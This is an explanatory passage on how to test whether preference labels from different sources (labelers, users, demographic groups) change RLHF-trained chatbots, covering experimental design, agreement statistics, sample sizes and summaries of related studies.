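Two sources can give clearly different labels and still produce chatbots that behave alike, for instance if all the candidate replies expressed the same values. Training can also turn a tiny difference in labels into a large one in behavior. Suppose 51 of 100 labelers prefer the candid reply about the sister's birthday dinner to the reassuring one, compared with 49 of 100 users. The starting model gives each reply half the time, and b, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.01, at the low end of the usual range. By the formula for idealized RLHF, training on the labelers' choices gives odds of (51/49)^(1/b), or about 55 to 1, in favor of the candid reply. That chatbot is candid 98% of the time, while the one trained on the users' choices is candid 2% of the time.

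A difference of two people in a hundred could easily be due to chance, so two random halves of one labeler pool could produce chatbots that differ just as much. Real training is less extreme than the formula, but a developer who trains one chatbot per source and sees them behave differently can't tell whether the sources caused the difference.

### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of the source, the developer has to keep everything else the same. People from each source should see the same prompts and candidate replies and answer the same question about them. The developer then combines their answers by the same rule and trains the same starting model on the same number of judgments. Anthropic's comparison of models trained on a public constitution and a company constitution came close to this, but it used only one constitution of each kind.

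Keeping the question the same also means giving people the same instructions. In an experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the same annotators labeled three similar sets of comparisons. When they saw only the conversation and the two replies, their labels improved a reward model by 0.4 points. When they also got guidelines and a description of what each task required, their labels improved it by 1.1 points. This result is uncertain, because reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment.

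Users of a deployed product don't fit this design easily because they write their own prompts and rate replies to their own problems. A developer could invite some of them to rate replies to the labelers' prompts instead. If they agree with the labelers, the original difference probably came from the situation rather than the people.

To test whether interaction matters, the developer should give everyone the same briefing and randomly assign them to judge alone or after discussion. If people could choose, the more talkative ones would probably join the discussion groups.

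Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the examples, so each source needs several runs. *ResponseRank* (2025), which presents a method for training reward models, reports its results on one public dataset over 30 random seeds. But repeated runs on the same labels don't show how much the outcome depends on which people took part. To measure that, the developer has to train on new samples of people from each source.

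Finally, the developer should test the models on prompts on which the two sources disagree, and should not choose those prompts from the training judgments alone. If both populations are evenly split on a prompt, samples of 20 people from each will differ by 20 percentage points or more about 27% of the time. A second sample from each source can confirm which disagreements are real. New people from both sources can then compare the models' replies without knowing which model produced them.

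Criteria written for each prompt can help show what changed. Hitzig and colleagues used their participants' criteria to compare two GPT-5 models on a parent's request for help talking to a child about being gay. Only one reply encouraged the parent to express unconditional love and included a short script, a difference that a win rate alone would not have revealed.

### Agreement between sources and within one source

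Two sources will never agree perfectly, because people within each source disagree with one another. The developer therefore needs to compare agreement between the sources with agreement between two random halves of one source. Suppose two halves of a labeler pool favor the same reply on 80% of prompts. If labelers and users also favor the same reply on 80%, the comparison shows no sign of a difference between the sources, whereas 65% would suggest one. All the samples should be the same size, because smaller samples agree less often.

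In *Cross-replication Reliability*, Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) express this idea as a formula. They analyzed four million judgments by people in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur, who labeled the emotions on faces in the same videos. They measured agreement between individuals, corrected for chance, then calculated

normalized agreement = agreement between sources / √(agreement within source 1 × agreement within source 2)

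A result near 1 means that people from different sources agree about as much as people from the same source do.

| Emotion | Cities | Within first city | Within second city | Between cities | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Awe | Mexico City, Budapest | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Contentment | Mexico City, Kuala Lumpur | 0.45 | 0.64 | −0.03 | −0.06 |

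People in the same city hardly agreed about awe either, so the figure of 0.08 does not by itself show a deep cultural divide. For contentment, each city had a fairly consistent view, but one city's view would not help predict the other's. High agreement within a labeler pool therefore doesn't show that anyone outside it would agree.

Simple agreement rates can also make a reversal look like a small difference. If 60% of labelers but only 40% of users prefer the candid reply, two labelers agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), and so do two users. A labeler and a user agree 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). The difference is four points, but the two reward models would rank the replies in opposite orders. If the sources had opposite majorities like this on every prompt, and each source favored the first reply on half the prompts, the normalized agreement would be −1.

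MultiPref, the dataset used in *ResponseRank*, would allow such a comparison. It has 10,461 pairs of replies, each judged by two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. A researcher could check whether the experts agree with each other more than they agree with the crowdworkers. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends repeating the labeling at different times, which would show whether a difference lasts.

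The same comparison works for trained models. Suppose a developer trains several chatbots on random halves of the labeler pool, and they give the candid reply on 55 to 65% of disputed prompts. A rate of 40% from a chatbot trained on users would be evidence of a difference, but a rate of 62% would not.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 60% of labelers' judgments and 63% of users' judgments favor the candid reply. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgments needed from each source is

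n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / (0.63 − 0.60)²

This comes to about 4,100. But judgments by the same person are not independent, since someone who values candor in one family quarrel will often value it in the next. If each person gives 20 judgments, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the developer has to multiply the total by

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

Each source then needs about 12,000 judgments from 600 people.

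However many judgments a pool of 40 labelers gives, they are worth at most 40 / 0.1 = 400 independent ones. That is enough to detect a gap of about ten points, but not one of three. A company that always uses the same 40 people can still measure how those people differ from its users, but it can't conclude much about labelers in general.

Discussion further increases the number of people needed, because members of a group influence one another. Suppose each group has ten members, and judgments by different members have a correlation of only 0.02. Each judgment is then also correlated with 180 judgments by the rest of the group, which raises the multiplier from 2.9 to 6.5. The developer would need about 1,340 people in 134 groups to estimate the share as precisely as with 600 people judging alone.

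Larger differences require much less data to detect. To distinguish 60% from 70%, about 1,000 judgments from 51 people in each source would be enough if each person judged alone.

### Models trained on different groups' ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on ratings by different social groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five replies to prompts about gender. An uncensored model wrote the replies, sometimes after being told to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. Participants rated qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness (recognizing and considering the user's feelings).

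The groups' ratings differed, though by less than the headline figures suggest. Ali and colleagues write that men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a reduction in odds (an odds ratio of 0.82). If 40% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 35% of comparable men would.

The researchers then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' replies from 0 to 1. In other experiments, they changed the rating scale, the aggregation rule or the training method. The training methods were Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the chatbot write several replies and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

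| Choice | Difference in toxicity | Difference in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Female or male raters | 0.035 | Not significant |
| Liberal or conservative raters | Not significant | 0.049 |
| White or Black raters | Not significant | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | 0.044 | – |
| All ratings or majority vote | 0.084 | – |
| All ratings or unanimous ones only | 0.203 | – |
| DPO or GRPO | 0.139 | 0.055 |

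For toxicity, the raters' gender mattered less than any of the technical choices in the table. The aggregation rule had more than twice the effect of gender, and the training method had four times the effect. For emotional awareness, the choice of raters mattered almost as much as the training method.

Part of the effect of aggregation may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gave the models 5,475 toxicity ratings, while a majority vote left one for each of 1,761 replies. Raters were unanimous on only about 15% of replies. However, averaging also left one rating per reply but reduced toxicity by 0.229, compared with 0.158 for majority voting and 0.242 for keeping every rating, so a majority vote evidently discards something useful that an average preserves.

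The differences between rater groups are small enough that chance could matter. Ali and colleagues don't describe training models on two random halves of the same group, which would help show whether chance alone could produce a difference of 0.046. The 138 Black participants supplied at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. Because participants rated randomly chosen replies, the models trained on Black raters' judgments also learned from largely different replies than those trained on White raters' judgments. The effects were consistent across the seven models, but all seven used the same ratings, so any quirk of the sample would have affected them all. Training also sometimes had large side effects. Training on White raters' judgments of emotional awareness raised the largest model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.5 points, while training on unanimous toxicity ratings lowered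 it by 5.5.

The direction of the effects is also puzzling, because Black and conservative participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than White and liberal participants did, but the models trained on Black and conservative participants' ratings scored lower. One explanation is that generous ratings for every reply don't teach a model which replies are better. GPT-4o-mini's scores may also reflect a view of emotional awareness closer to that of the White and liberal raters. Two experts agreed with about 85% of those scores on a sample of 50 replies, but Black and conservative raters did not judge the finished models, so the experiment is weak evidence that the models trained on their ratings would have served them worse.

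No replication appears to have come out in 2026. The participants judged alone, so the results don't show how training on judgments made after discussion would affect a model.

### Values the model already has

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, which has tendencies of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Earlier work had compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

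Across 54 versions of such questions, the Llama-based models tended to favor words about individual achievement, while the Gemma-based models tended to favor words about relationships. The underlying language models showed the same contrast before any preference training.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed during the first third of training but never closed. Roughly 100,000 comparisons were needed to counteract the difference, and even that did not close the gap between either model and one built on Alibaba's Qwen.

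The choice between the two preference datasets made little difference. That is weak evidence about the choice of judges, because the researchers had not selected the datasets to represent people with different values. Scoring single words is also very different from advising someone about a family quarrel. But the results are a good reason to compare sources on more than one starting model, since any one model might have a tendency that hides or exaggerates the sources' effect.

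Models also pick up values from the example conversations that teach them to follow instructions. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions Llama and Qwen models took on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training a small Llama model on WildChat's conversations between users and ChatGPT raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead, a set of machine-written examples, raised its share of answers supporting immigration by 15 points.

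Preference training on two popular datasets usually changed these positions much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, where preferred and rejected replies mostly took similar positions but differed in style. They call the changes minimal, although support on climate questions rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another.

To test this explanation, they created pairs of replies that took opposite positions on immigration. When they marked the supportive replies as better, DPO raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points, but PPO, a reinforcement-learning method common in RLHF, did not change it. When they reversed every label, support under PPO fell by only two points. Two sources that disagreed about every pair could therefore have produced nearly identical chatbots. A weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model allowed larger changes,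 so a developer should try more than one penalty strength before concluding that the source doesn't matter.

### Whose opinions trained models express

Before these experiments, researchers mostly compared finished models with opinion surveys. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and well-off Americans than its base models did. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that alignment training could also create disparities between English dialects and in how well models matched opinions from different countries.

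These results made it plausible that a narrow labeler pool passes its opinions on to the model. But such comparisons can't isolate the labelers' effect, because example conversations, the developers' written instructions and their choice of training methods also shaped the models.

A model can also match a population's most common answer while missing its range of opinion, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) presents evidence that standard training may make this worse.

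Newer measurements suggest that training a model for a particular population doesn't reliably make it more representative. In *Population Fidelity* (2026), fine-tuning for German culture brought models closer to the survey answers of demographic groups in 42.5% of 1,440 comparisons and moved them further away in 49.7%. Even for groups within Germany, it helped in only 18 of 48 comparisons. Fine-tuning for Mexican culture also helped in 18 of 48 comparisons within Mexico.

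*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested how well 11 models could judge as a member of a given group would, which a developer might try instead of recruiting people. Each model had a base version and a version trained to follow instructions. Naming a group brought the base versions' judgments closer to that group's for nearly every group. In the instruction-trained versions, it improved the match with majority groups but worsened the match with minority groups, mainly on offensiveness. These versions tended to give higher offensiveness ratings when a group was named, whether or not its members took more offense. A developer who used one in place of minority labelers could therefore train a chatbot on a stereotype of them.
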